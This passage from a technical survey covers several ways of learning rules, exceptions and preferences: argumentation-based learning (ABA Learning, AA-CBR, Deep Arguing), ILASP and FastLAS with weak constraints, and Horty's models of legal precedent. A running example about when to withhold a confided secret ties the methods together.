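Now the confidence and the danger attack each other. In case f, `alpha(f)` leads to `c_beta(f)`, which defeats `beta(f)`, and `beta(f)` leads to `c_alpha(f)`, which defeats `alpha(f)`. We can accept either assumption and reject the other, so we withhold the secret in one stable extension but not in another. Cases e and g have the same two resolutions. Together the three cases produce eight stable extensions, exactly one of which matches all nine labels.

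Under the cautious standard of 2023, this theory fails on case e because some stable extensions lack `withhold(e)`. The 2024 version uses brave learning, which requires only that *one* stable extension contain all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, so the theory passes. But the theory has no condition for whether somebody is handling the danger, and it allows both answers for any new secret that was told in confidence and puts someone at risk.

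De Angelis and colleagues' own example shows why someone might still want the weaker standard. It is a variant of the Nixon diamond, a puzzle about a man who is both a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist, and a Republican, and so presumably not. In their data, a and b are both Quakers and Republicans, but a is a pacifist and b is not. No rule about religion and party can separate them, and FOLD would have to list one of them by name. The brave learner produces these rules, where `beta` means "normal Republican":

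```
abnormal_quaker(X) ← republican(X), beta(X).
c_beta(X) ← quaker(X), normal_quaker(X).
pacifist(X) ← democrat(X).
```

The background knowledge already contains the rule that normal Quakers are pacifists. Now a and b can each be either a normal Quaker or a normal Republican, but not both. In one stable extension, a is the normal Quaker and b is the normal Republican, which matches the labels. De Angelis and colleagues note that other extensions get a or b wrong, so cautious reasoning would not work here.

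This could be useful for data about human judgments, because people judge identical descriptions differently. A theory that leaves the outcome open represents this disagreement more faithfully than a list of names would. But the brave standard also lets the program leave a question open when the data could answer it, as with cases e and f. One safeguard would be to check afterwards whether each training example comes out right in every stable extension. For the secrets, this check would flag e, f and g, and someone could then look for a recorded feature that separates them.

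### How an answer set solver does the search

At every step the program needs to know whether the current framework fits the examples and, if not, which facts would repair it. De Angelis and colleagues leave both questions to Clingo, an answer set solver. They translate the learning problem as follows:

- An assumption `alpha(X)` becomes the rule "`alpha(X)` holds if `c_alpha(X)` cannot be derived".
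- A positive example becomes a constraint that rules out every answer set without it, and a negative example becomes a constraint that rules out every answer set with it.
- For each predicate that the program may learn, a choice rule allows the solver to add any facts it likes, and an instruction to minimize tells it to add as few as possible.

When the program adds `alpha` to the rule about confidences, for example, the solver can mark any of the nine cases as an exception. It must mark f and g, and any further exception would add to the total, so it returns only those two.

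De Angelis and colleagues prove that this translation has an answer set exactly when the learning problem has a solution, so the program can detect an unsolvable problem before it starts to generalize. Whether a solution exists can depend on which predicates the program may learn. Adding a desired fact sometimes completes an argument that defeats its own assumption. No stable extension then exists, and the program may need to add a fact about another predicate to restore one.

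They also prove that a fresh assumption with suitable exceptions can always repair a fold that generalizes too much. Any theory the algorithm returns fits the examples in the brave sense and contains no learned facts about named cases. If folding always ends, the algorithm terminates, because reusing assumptions prevents it from inventing new ones forever. This reuse can also make it fail when a solution exists but needs another assumption. A variant always finds a solution if there is one, but it may keep facts about some named cases, much as FOLD does with its lists.

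The experiments compared learning times with those of ILASP, another system that learns answer set programs. Both had 15 minutes for each problem. These are seven of the ten:

| Problem | Positive / negative examples | ABA Learning | ILASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying birds | 4 / 2 | 0.01 s | 0.09 s |
| Courtroom | 2 / 2 | 0.01 s | 1.84 s |
| Tax law | 2 / 2 | 0.02 s | 0.66 s |
| Nixon diamond, larger version | 3 / 2 | 0.01 s | no solution |
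| Acute | 21 / 19 | 0.04 s | no solution |
| Autism | 189 / 515 | 23.43 s | out of time |
| Breast cancer | 241 / 458 | 16.32 s | out of time |

ILASP found no solution when the vocabulary it was given could not express one. When De Angelis and colleagues added predicates that matched the assumptions their own program had invented, ILASP solved the "acute" problem in about 37 seconds. The comparison therefore mostly supports the claim that automatically inventing assumptions saves the user work. It measures only the time needed to fit the given examples, so we don't know how well the theories would predict new cases. We also don't know how many of the 704 autism cases the learned theory decides, and how many it fits only by choosing a convenient extension.

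Tirsi, Proietti and Toni (2023) built a separate implementation, *ABALearn*, for users with little expertise. It uses the cautious standard, needs minimal information about the learning problem and can also learn circular debates. They report that it is competitive with the best alternatives.

### Judged cases as arguments

Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni proposed abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) in 2016. It keeps the cases instead of turning them into rules, as ABA Learning does. Gould and Toni (2025) explain in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* that each past case stands for a general rule in favor of its outcome, and more specific cases with the opposite outcome are its exceptions.

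In the standard version, one case is more specific than another if it has all of the other's features and at least one more. A case attacks a more general case with the opposite outcome, unless another case with the attacker's outcome lies between them in specificity. The method adds a default case with no features, whose outcome applies when no past case successfully attacks it.

For the secrets, let the default outcome be "do not withhold". Cases a to d have one feature, `confided`, and the opposite outcome, so they attack the default case. Cases f and g add danger and attack a to d. Case e adds handling and attacks f and g. (It also attacks h, but this makes no difference to the verdicts.) Case e does not attack the default case directly, because a to d already do so with fewer features. With an arrow for "attacks", the main line of the debate is:

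```
e → f, g → a, b, c, d → default case
```

To decide a new case, we first drop every past case with a feature that the new one lacks. For a confided secret with an unhandled danger, this removes e and h. Nothing then attacks f and g, so they defeat a to d, and the default outcome stands, which is not to withhold. If somebody is handling the danger, e is relevant again and defeats f and g. Cases a to d then defeat the default case, so we withhold.

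This gives the same verdict as the nested program for all eight combinations of features. AA-CBR doesn't need to invent an assumption or choose a fold, and a reader can trace each decision to cases that somebody judged. But AA-CBR cannot ignore irrelevant features. If the table also recorded the day of the week and f had happened on a Tuesday, f would not apply to an otherwise identical secret on a Wednesday.

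Gould and Toni's tests show how much this can matter. On the mushroom data, AA-CBR reached an accuracy of 0.48, with an average recall of 0.50 and an average precision of 0.24 over the two classes. A program that gave every mushroom the same label would get the same scores. This happens because they encoded each possible value, such as "narrow gills" or "broad gills", as a separate feature, and every mushroom has one value for each property. No mushroom can then have all of another's features plus an extra one, so a past mushroom is relevant only to mushrooms identical to it, and nearly all mushrooms get the default label.

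An earlier hybrid, ANNA, uses a neural network to select features and then runs AA-CBR on them. With 22 selected features, it classified 84% of the mushrooms correctly. Another variant lets people specify which features matter more. Gould and Toni report that this improved performance in a medical application where the preferences came from clinical knowledge, although such preferences aren't always obvious.

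### Learning how strongly cases attack each other

Gould and Toni's own system, Gradual AA-CBR, learns the importance of features from the data. It gives every case a base score between 0 and 1, and every connection between two cases a weight. Cases with different outcomes attack each other, with negative weights, and cases with the same outcome support each other, with positive ones. Each possible outcome has a target argument. The system updates the strength of every argument repeatedly:

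```
new strength = max(0, base score + sum of (weight × strength of each attacker or supporter))
```

An argument with a base score of 0.5 and a single attacker of strength 0.6, connected by a weight of −0.5, has a final strength of 0.2. The system predicts the outcome whose target argument ends up strongest. The strengths usually change smoothly with the weights, so the system can adjust the weights by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

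The direction of an attack still depends on which case is more exceptional, but the system now decides this by computing a weighted sum of each case's features. The case with the higher sum counts as more exceptional. The comparison below gives accuracy, with a neural network without hidden layers as the baseline.

| Data set | AA-CBR | ANNA | Neural network | Gradual AA-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
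| Mushrooms | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Glioma (brain tumors) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | | | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Iris flowers | | | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These are the best results Gould and Toni observed, and training often fails. The system tends to start by predicting one class for everything and can get stuck there. It learned with 79% of the starting weights they tried on the iris data, but with only 16% on breast cancer and 11% on glioma.

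Gould and Toni's next system, *Deep Arguing* (2026), addresses several of these problems. It uses deep neural networks to compute the base scores and compare cases on many learned features at once, and it keeps only five representative cases per class as arguments. Training penalizes wrong predictions, circular attacks (which can make strengths oscillate) and unnecessary connections. Another penalty keeps every case more exceptional than the target arguments.

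The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over classes and five runs. The neural networks in the comparison use the same feature extractors as Deep Arguing.

| Data set | Deep Arguing | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Bank marketing | 76.8 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Chess endgames | 75.9 | 82.4 | 56.5 |
| Forest cover | 67.1 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
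| Glioma | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Higgs boson | 76.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84.0 | 82.7 | |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.3 | 93.5 | |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.8 | 81.4 | |

Deep Arguing scores close to the neural network on every tabular dataset except chess. Its leads on digits and clothing are weak evidence, because the baseline's scores there varied by about five points between runs. On the census and glioma data, an ordinary decision tree does almost as well, although the tree could have up to about a thousand nodes.

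Gradual AA-CBR ran out of memory on five of the six tables and scored 34.1 on glioma, where its own paper had reported an F1 score of 0.86. The new experiment used a different feature extractor and averaged five runs instead of taking the best one. If only 11% of starting weights work, all five runs will fail more than half the time, so the two results may be compatible. Without many restarts, users of the older system should expect something closer to the lower score.

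*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) also applies the approach to images. Its system separates a picture into objects, then classifies the picture by using past pictures as arguments for and against possible classifications. The paper reports results competitive with leading models on CLEVR-Hans, a set of artificial scenes.

Gould and Toni argue that the graph of arguments makes Deep Arguing interpretable. The graph does compute the prediction, so it isn't an explanation added afterwards. But for CIFAR-10 it contains 50 past images and ten target arguments, and Gould and Toni acknowledge that the full graph is complex. Their printed explanation for a picture of a ship shows only ships and trucks, and only connections with a weight above 0.25 in either direction. In it, the model treats ships as more exceptional than trucks, which means that the network's internal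 numbers for ships are higher on average. Readers can't check that against anything they know about ships. In the secrets example, they can see that e is more specific than f because somebody is handling the danger, and can dispute whether that should matter. Deep Arguing also cannot use background knowledge, and Gould and Toni leave letting people specify their own preferences to future work.

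## ILASP, which learns programs and ranked preferences from comparisons

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) learns rules and exceptions from judged cases, as FOLD and ABA Learning do. It can also learn a ranking from comparisons such as "this journey is better than that one". Mark Law, Alessandra Russo and Krysia Broda of Imperial College London published the first version in 2014. Unlike FOLD, which searches greedily, ILASP is guaranteed to find the best theory among those the user allows, given enough time and memory.

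### What the user supplies

*The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes a learning task as having three parts. The background knowledge is a fixed program. The mode bias declares which predicates may appear in the conclusions and conditions of learned rules, and ILASP uses it to list every candidate rule. The examples describe what the finished program should and should not produce.

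For the nine secrets, suppose every candidate rule concludes `withhold` and may use the three recorded features as conditions. Each feature can appear, appear with "not" or be left out, giving 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 candidate rules. Any set of these rules is a possible theory, so there are 2²⁷ theories, or about 134 million.

An example describes part of an answer set. It lists atoms that must be in the answer set (inclusions), atoms that must not be in it (exclusions), and a context, which is a small program that applies to this example only. Cases a and f look like this:

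```
#pos(a, {withhold}, {}, {confided.}).
#pos(f, {}, {withhold}, {confided. danger.}).
```

Law, Russo and Broda (2016), in *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples*, added contexts so that facts about one case would not apply to another. In their illustration, somebody goes out on a dry day and stays in on a rainy day. If the fact "raining" were in the shared background, it would be raining in both examples, and no rule could explain the difference.

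Case f is a "positive" example here even though its label is "do not withhold". In ILASP, a positive example requires at least one answer set that fits its description, and a negative example requires that no answer set fit its description. Users can therefore choose between the brave and cautious standards for each case. To require `withhold` in every answer set for case a, we add a negative example that describes an answer set without it.

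ILASP can also learn from positive examples that an outcome can go either way. Law and colleagues give it two observations of three coins, in which the second and third coins land differently each time. ILASP learns that any coin lands on heads if it doesn't land on tails, and on tails if it doesn't land on heads. Given only one of the observations, it lists how the three coins fell, because that program is shorter.

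### Short theories and expensive exceptions

ILASP measures the length of a theory in literals, counting each conclusion and each condition as one. Real data contains mistakes, so the user can also give every example a penalty, which a theory pays if it doesn't cover that example. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, define the quantity that ILASP minimizes:

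```
score = number of literals + sum of the penalties of uncovered examples
```

ILASP must cover every example that has an infinite penalty. If all nine secrets have infinite penalties, it returns the two flat rules, "withhold if confided and no danger" and "withhold if confided and handled", because it searches for the shortest theory. These rules have six literals, while the nested program with `ab0` and `ab1` has eight. The shorter program doesn't show the conflict between confidence and danger.

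Allowing one abnormality predicate in the candidate rules produces a tie, because the rules "withhold if confided and not `ab0`" and "`ab0` if danger and not handled" also total six literals. This program at least represents danger as an exception to keeping a confidence, but ILASP scores it no better than the program it ties with.

When penalties are finite, an exception improves a theory's score only if it saves more in penalties than it adds in length. The table shows four theories for the secrets, using the original 27 candidate rules and the same penalty for every case.

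| Theory | Literals | Cases missed | Score, penalty 2 | Score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 0 | a, b, c, d, e | 10 | 20 |
| withhold if confided | 2 | f, g | 6 | 10 |
| withhold if confided and no danger | 3 | e | **5** | 7 |
| the two flat rules | 6 | none | 6 | **6** |

At a penalty of 2, ILASP treats case e as noise, because the rule that would cover it adds three literals and avoids a penalty of only 2. At a penalty of 4, it learns the rule. Recording every case twice would have the same effect as doubling the penalties.

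A user can set a high ILASP penalty for cases where a mistake would be dangerous, whereas FOLD-SE's limit on rare exceptions doesn't take consequences into account. Law and colleagues also used high penalties when ILASP had to learn from descriptions of surveillance video when two people start or stop meeting. The data contained 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, and the group of people meeting changed in only 22 of them. They gave those 22 a penalty of 100, because otherwise ILASP would probably have learned no rules.

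The resulting theory had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for OLED, a system built for this kind of task, but ILASP took more than five times as long. People chose the penalties, which partly determine which exceptions appear, so anyone who checks a theory learned this way should see the penalties along with the rules.

### Searching by counterexample

The recent versions of ILASP avoid testing millions of theories one by one. Law (2021), in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, describes a loop with four steps:

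1. Find the best theory that satisfies the constraints collected so far. At the start there are none, so this is the empty theory.
2. Look for an example that the theory fails to cover. If there is none, return the theory.
3. Work out why the example is uncovered, and turn the reason into a constraint on which rules a theory may or must contain.
4. Check whether the same constraint applies to other examples, then return to step 1.

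Here is one possible run on the nine secrets, with infinite penalties and the original 27 candidate rules. A rule "applies" to a case if all its conditions hold in that case.

| Best theory so far | Counterexample | New constraint |
|---|---|---|
| no rules | a | include at least one rule that applies to a |
| always withhold | i | include no rule that applies to i |
| withhold if confided | f | include no rule that applies to f |
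| withhold if confided and no danger | e | include at least one rule that applies to e |
| the same, plus "withhold if handled" | h | include no rule that applies to h |
| the two flat rules | none | |

Each constraint excludes many theories at once. For example, eight of the 27 rules apply to case a, so the first constraint eliminates every theory built only from the other 19. The search needed five of the nine cases, because b, c and d have the same features as a, and g has the same features as f.

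Step 4 matters when examples have finite penalties. A theory that violates the constraint from case a also fails on b, c and d. After step 4, ILASP counts four penalties against such a theory instead of one, and doesn't have to find the other three failures separately.

Law tested whether ILASP could learn to tell if a graph has a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to the start. With 5% of the labels wrong, an older version, ILASP2i, took 237 seconds on 60 graphs and exceeded the 30-minute limit on 120. ILASP4 took at most 9 seconds on 60 graphs and 25 on 120. Its predecessor, ILASP3, computes a complete description of the theories that cover each counterexample. ILASP4 computes only a partial description, so it may have to process the same example again later, but it is usually faster overall.

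Law proves that the loop terminates and returns an optimal theory whenever a solution exists. ILASP therefore has no special difficulty with the third-reviewer example that FOLD failed on, because it compares whole theories rather than single conditions.

An optimal score on the training examples doesn't guarantee good predictions, as Law and colleagues acknowledge, but it often seems to help. ILASP3 had a higher F1 score than Inspire, a related system that searches only approximately, on all ten tasks that involved splitting sentences into phrases. ILASP also handles random errors in the training labels well. In the graph experiment, it classified well over 90% of new graphs correctly even when 20% of the labels were wrong. When more than half of the labels are wrong, it tends to learn the opposite rule, which is the right response if the labels are its only evidence. In a test on numbers,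 for example, it learned "greater than or equal to" instead of "less than".

### What FastLAS gives up for speed

ILASP lists all candidate rules before it starts. This is easy with 27 rules, but ten yes-or-no features already allow 59,049 rules of the same kind, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. FastLAS, a related system from 2020, never builds the full list. D'Asaro (2026), in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*, explains that it computes a small set of rules for each example, chosen so that at least one optimal theory can still be built from them. For a small vocabulary about birds, ILASP listed ten candidate rules, while FastLAS, given a single example, kept one.

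FastLAS also lets users define what makes a theory good. For example, they could set larger penalties for conditions that are hard to verify or features they would rather not see in a rule. The user has to supply some such measure, since FastLAS has no built-in preference for short theories.

In exchange, FastLAS can learn fewer kinds of theory. *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) notes that FastLAS cannot learn recursive rules, which use their own conclusion as a condition. Law wrote in 2021 that it also could not invent predicates or learn weak constraints. Without predicate invention, it could find the two flat rules for the secrets but could not introduce `ab0` by itself. FastLAS still cannot learn weak constraints, which ILASP uses to represent preferences. According to D'Asaro, version 2.2.0 rejects them as a syntax error.

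### Why ordinary examples cannot teach preferences

A hard constraint in a logic program removes answer sets, while a weak constraint only penalizes those in which its conditions hold. If each answer set is a possible timetable, a weak constraint can penalize timetables that use Monday mornings without ruling them out.

Positive and negative examples can only specify which answer sets should exist. Law, Russo and Broda (2015), in *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming*, point out that no such example can lead ILASP to learn a weak constraint. Deleting the weak constraints from a theory doesn't change its answer sets, so it covers the same examples with fewer literals, and the shortest theory will never contain a weak constraint.

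ILASP learns preferences from ordering examples, each of which contains two descriptions of answer sets and marks one as better. Later versions also allow other relations, including "equally good".

A weak constraint has a weight, which is the cost it charges, and a level, which is its importance. To compare two answer sets, we add up the costs of each at the highest level. The one with the lower total wins, and lower levels count only if there is a tie. Law and colleagues show three weak constraints that ILASP learned about journeys:

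```
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_crime_rating(L, C), C > 3. [1@3, L, C]
:~ leg_mode(L, bus). [1@2, L]
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_distance(L, D). [D@1, L, D]
```

The brackets contain the weight, followed by the @ sign and the level. This traveler most wants to avoid walking through areas with a crime rating above 3. Among journeys equal in that respect, they prefer the one with the fewest buses, then the one with the least walking.

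The remaining terms in the brackets determine what ILASP counts separately, so a reader who overlooks them can misread the preference. Suppose a weak constraint penalizes interview slots in an academic's timetable. With `[1@1, Day, Slot]`, it adds a penalty for every interview slot. With `[1@1, Day]`, it adds one penalty for each day that has any interviews, and with `[1@1]`, it adds one penalty if there are any interviews at all.

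Ordering examples can be brave or cautious because a description may fit several answer sets. For example, a timetable with both Monday slots filled and nothing on Tuesday might be preferred to any timetable that includes the first slot on each day. The second description doesn't specify whether the other slots are filled. A brave ordering requires the preference to hold for at least one pair of matching timetables, and a cautious ordering requires it for every pair.

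Penalizing each day used satisfies the cautious version, because the first timetable uses one day and all the others use two. Penalizing each slot used satisfies only the brave version, because the first timetable ranks above those with three or four interviews but ties with the one that has a single interview on each day.

Cautious orderings that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, have no solution. A cycle of brave orderings sometimes has one, because each ordering can hold for a different pair of answer sets. Brave and cautious orderings are equivalent when every description fits exactly one answer set, as in the examples that follow.

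### Strict ranking or trade-off

Suppose we want to learn how someone weighs risks of harm against breaches of confidence. Each option leaves some number of people at risk and breaks some number of confidences. We ask them to choose between speaking, which breaks one confidence, and staying silent, which leaves one person at risk. They prefer to speak.

```
#pos(speak, {}, {}, {breach(1).}).
#pos(silent, {}, {}, {risk(1).}).
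#brave_ordering(speak, silent, <).
```

The shortest theory that fits has one literal, which penalizes risks, and doesn't mention confidences. If we allow negative weights, as Law and colleagues did in their timetable example, an equally short theory that rewards breaking confidences also fits. To exclude both theories, we add a second comparison, in which nobody is at risk either way and the person prefers not to break a confidence.

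Two quite different theories now fit. One puts the considerations on separate levels:

```
:~ risk(X). [1@2, X]
:~ breach(X). [1@1, X]
```

The other puts them on the same level with different weights:

```
:~ risk(X). [2@1, X]
:~ breach(X). [1@1, X]
```

With separate levels, avoiding a risk always comes first, no matter how many confidences are broken, whereas with weights, a risk is exactly as bad as two breaches. Both theories have two literals because ILASP counts only the conditions of a weak constraint, not its weight or level. We therefore couldn't infer anything about the person from which theory ILASP chose.

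| Options | Separate levels | Weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| one breach or one risk | one breach | one breach (cost 1 against 2) |
| no breach or one breach, with no risk | no breach | no breach (0 against 1) |
| two breaches or one risk | two breaches | undecided (2 against 2) |
| three breaches or one risk | three breaches | one risk (3 against 2) |

No number of comparisons like the first two would distinguish the levels from the weights. Suppose an option leaves *r* fewer people at risk than its alternative but breaks *b* more confidences. The levels always rank it higher, and so do the weights if *b* is less than 2*r*. The two theories also agree if the options involve equal risk, or if one is better in both respects. They differ only when the option breaks at least two more confidences for each person it protects. At exactly two, the weights give a tie.

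One answer to such a question is more informative than the other. Someone who accepts one risk to avoid three breaches has shown, unless they made a mistake, that they don't rank risk strictly above confidence. Accepting the three breaches only rules out weights on risk up to 3, so a weight of 4 would still fit. If no option in the data breaks more than ten confidences, a weight of 11 gives the same answers as a strict ranking throughout. The ranking could then summarize the data accurately and still misrepresent what the person would do if a hundred confidences were at stake.

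### Journeys chosen by simulated travelers

The first large tests of preference learning used journeys. Law and colleagues reported in 2016 that ILASP2i reached at least 85% accuracy with around 40 comparisons, and up to 93% when the examples also included equally good journeys.

In 2018 they tested whether ILASP3 could recover preferences from noisy comparisons. For each of 50 tasks, they chose one to three weak constraints as the "true" preferences of an imaginary traveler. These concerned the mode of transport, distance and crime rating of each part of the journey. They used the constraints to generate up to 200 comparisons, half with a strict preference and half with a tie, and then falsified some of the answers.

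ILASP's average accuracy was above 90% even with 20% of the answers wrong, and fell to just under 80% with 40% wrong. It took about a minute for 200 comparisons.

This is good evidence that the search works, but only weak evidence that ILASP can learn real people's preferences. The imaginary travelers had preferences that ILASP could express, because Law and colleagues drew them from its list of candidates. Their errors were also random. Real people may make the same mistake repeatedly, or care about something the data doesn't record, such as the view.

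### Cars and sushi chosen by people

Law and colleagues took real preferences from a survey that another team had published in 2013. In the survey, 60 people each compared ten cars in pairs, making 45 comparisons per person. The cars differed in body type, transmission, engine size and whether they were hybrids. ILASP3 learned a separate theory for each person.

Law and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In version A, they held back a tenth of each person's comparisons for testing, as an earlier study of the same data had done. They recognized that this makes the test too easy, because some held-back comparisons can be inferred from the rest. If somebody prefers car 1 to car 2 and car 2 to car 3, they presumably prefer car 1 to car 3. In version B, they therefore held back all nine comparisons involving one car, so that ILASP had to predict how the person would rank a car that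 appeared in none of the training comparisons.

| Method | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| ILASP3 | 0.880 | 0.863 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | |
| Decision tree | 0.747 | |
| Aleph | 0.729 | |

The figures for the other methods come from the earlier study. ILASP3 did better on the hard version than the other methods did on the easy one, although it still got about one comparison in seven wrong. Law and colleagues offer two explanations for its lead over Aleph. Aleph doesn't guarantee an optimal theory, and the ordinary rules it learns about which car is better can't express everything that weak constraints can. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

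One theory that ILASP learned for the first participant ranks four preferences, from most to least important:

1. hybrid cars over others
2. automatic sedans
3. smaller engines
4. sedans over SUVs

This list is much easier to read than a support vector machine, and the participant could dispute any line of it. But the strict order may be an artifact, because with only ten cars we could get the same ranking by putting all four preferences on one level and giving them different enough weights. So the list doesn't show that this person would refuse to give up a hybrid for a sufficiently small engine.

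Some participants gave intransitive answers, for example preferring car 1 to car 2, car 2 to car 3, and car 3 to car 1. No set of weak constraints can reproduce such a cycle, because the rankings they define are always transitive. Law and colleagues don't report how many people gave such answers. They handled the cycles by penalizing uncovered comparisons. ILASP left at least one comparison in each cycle uncovered and searched for the theory with the lowest total score.

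That is reasonable if the person got tired or clicked the wrong button, but less so if they care about different things in different comparisons, such as fuel when one car is a hybrid and looks when neither is. The learned theory is always consistent, so a reader can't tell from it when the person's answers were inconsistent. It would help to print the uncovered comparisons next to the theory, much as FOLD lists cases that fit no rule, and ask the person about them.

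A third data set contained rankings of ten kinds of sushi. For its first 60 people, ILASP3 correctly predicted 84% of the held-out comparisons, a decision tree 81%, Aleph 78% and a support vector machine 76%. This test had the same flaw as version A. Everyone's ranking was consistent this time, but Law and colleagues still allowed for noise, since someone might choose sushi by a quality other than the seven recorded.

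In both studies, accuracy meant the share of comparisons predicted correctly. Law and colleagues used existing survey data and did not report whether participants recognized the learned rankings as their own.

Their comparisons are also with methods from before 2018, and more recent papers have often used ILASP for other purposes. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) combines it with language models. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses its noise penalties to learn reward machines, which track a software agent's progress through a task. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses weak constraints again, but to describe a neural network's preferences.

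## Inferring priorities among factors and values from decided legal cases

A judge who decides a lawsuit compares the reasons for each side, much as the car buyers in the ILASP experiments compared two options and said which they preferred. Researchers in AI and law infer from such decisions which reasons outweigh which, then work out what that ranking requires in the next case. Court decisions are good data in that judges make them with care and often explain them. But opinions rarely state the ranking outright, so the inferred ranking depends heavily on how people describe the case to the program.

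### Factors, reasons and outcomes

The usual description lists factors, which are legally relevant features that each favor one side. The approach comes from HYPO and CATO, two early programs for arguing with precedents. Much of the work concerns trade secrets, where a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential business information. Here are five factors from that field:

| Factor | Meaning | Favors |
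|---|---|---|
| p1 | the defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff | plaintiff |
| p2 | the plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff |
| d1 | the information is available elsewhere | defendant |
| d2 | competitors could reverse-engineer the product | defendant |
| d3 | the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant |

Somebody has to decide in advance which side each factor favors, which AA-CBR doesn't require.

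A decided case consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason the court gave. The reason is a set of present factors that favor the winner. It can omit some such factors, because a court may consider them unnecessary. The reason and the outcome form a default rule, such as "if the defendant deceived the plaintiff, find for the plaintiff", which opposing factors can outweigh.

### What one decision implies about the next

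Suppose that a precedent contained p1, p2, d1 and d2, and that the court found for the plaintiff because of p1. The court evidently thought that deception outweighed both of the defendant's factors. The philosopher John Horty turned this observation into the reason model, which he published in 2011. In the model, a decision ranks a set of factors V for the winner above a set of factors U for the loser if two conditions hold:

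- every factor in U was present in the case
- V contains the court's whole reason

In the example, p1 outranks d1 and d2, both separately and together. Any larger set of factors favoring the plaintiff that contains p1 also outranks them, because adding support for the plaintiff can't weaken the plaintiff's position. The decision implies nothing about d3, which was absent, or about p2 on its own.

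A later court must keep the ranking consistent. Suppose a new case contains only p1 and d1. A decision for the defendant would have to rest on d1, which would rank d1 above p1. The precedent ranks p1 above d1, so the court must find for the plaintiff.

If the new case also contains d3, the court can decide either way. It can follow the precedent, which would add the priority that p1 outranks d1 and d3 together. Or it can *distinguish* the precedent by pointing out that the earlier plaintiff had not told outsiders the secret, and find for the defendant because of d3. This ranks d3 above p1, which contradicts no earlier priority. The reason for the ruling has to include d3, because a ruling for the defendant based on d1 alone would create the same contradiction as before.

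Either ruling then constrains later courts, so the ranking grows one decision at a time. Researchers have used the same mechanism to teach norms to machines.

### When only the outcome is known

Horty's other model, the result model, does not use the court's reason. It assumes only that all the winner's factors together outweighed all the loser's. We learn from the same precedent that p1 and p2 together outweigh d1 and d2, but not that p1 alone would have been enough. Under this model, a court could decide the case with p1 and d1 either way, because the new plaintiff took no security measures and these might have decided the first case.

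The five factors allow 32 combinations. Under the reason model, which uses the court's reason for its decision, the precedent settles the eight that contain p1 but not d3. Under the result model, which ignores that reason, it settles only the four of those eight that also contain p2.

The extra information is only as reliable as the person who extracts it. If an opinion discusses both the deception and the security measures, one reader may record p1 as the reason and another may record p1 and p2. The first reading settles the case with p1 and d1, but the second leaves it open. Two careful people could therefore derive different priorities from the same opinion even if they agree on the facts and the outcome.

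In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) remove the difference between the models by deleting the factors favoring the winner that the court did not rely on and treating what remains as a decided case. In the example, this gives an imaginary case with p1, d1 and d2 that the plaintiff wins. They prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier gives the right outcome for all these trimmed cases and never changes an outcome when factors favoring the winner are added or factors favoring the loser are removed.

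We can use this to test a program that predicts court decisions by giving it p1, d1 and d2 and checking whether it predicts a win for the plaintiff. If it doesn't, it violates the precedent, even if its overall accuracy is high and it predicts the original case correctly.

### When precedents conflict

Both models assume that the existing decisions are consistent. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give a small example in which they aren't:

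| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | plaintiff |
| 2 | security measures, deception | reverse-engineerable | defendant |
| 3 | security measures, deception | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | to be decided |

The plaintiff won case 1 but lost case 2, despite having a stronger claim in case 2. Case 3 is at least as strong for the plaintiff as case 1, so under case 1 the plaintiff should win, but it is also at least as strong for the defendant as case 2, so under case 2 the defendant should win.

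The original reason model defines a court's duties only when its precedents are consistent, so it doesn't cover a court whose precedents conflict. If we dropped that requirement, the model would forbid every ruling in every case, even cases unrelated to the conflict, because no new ruling can make an inconsistent set of decisions consistent.

Horty suggested a weaker duty, which Canavotto worked out in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022). Under this duty, a court need not repair old contradictions but must not add new ones. She proves that this rule always permits at least one ruling, so a court is never obliged to decide a case both ways. When the precedents are consistent, the rule reduces to the original model.

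To apply it, we compare a proposed ruling with two kinds of precedent:

- A *defeater* is a precedent with the opposite outcome. Its reason is present in the new case, and the reason proposed for the new ruling was present in the precedent and lost.
- A *supporter* is a precedent with the same outcome. The new ruling's reason includes the precedent's reason, and every opposing factor in the new case was also present in the precedent.

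The court may make any ruling except one that has a defeater and no supporter. If we know only the outcomes of the first two cases and treat all the winner's factors as the reason for each outcome, then in case 3 a ruling for the plaintiff based on security measures has case 1 as a supporter and case 2 as a defeater. A ruling for the defendant based on reverse engineering has case 2 as a supporter and case 1 as a defeater, so the court may rule either way.

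Canavotto shows that conflicting precedents can still settle a case. The example concerns people who moved abroad and want to change where they pay income tax, with their home country as the plaintiff.

| Person | For the home country | For the taxpayer | Winner and reason |
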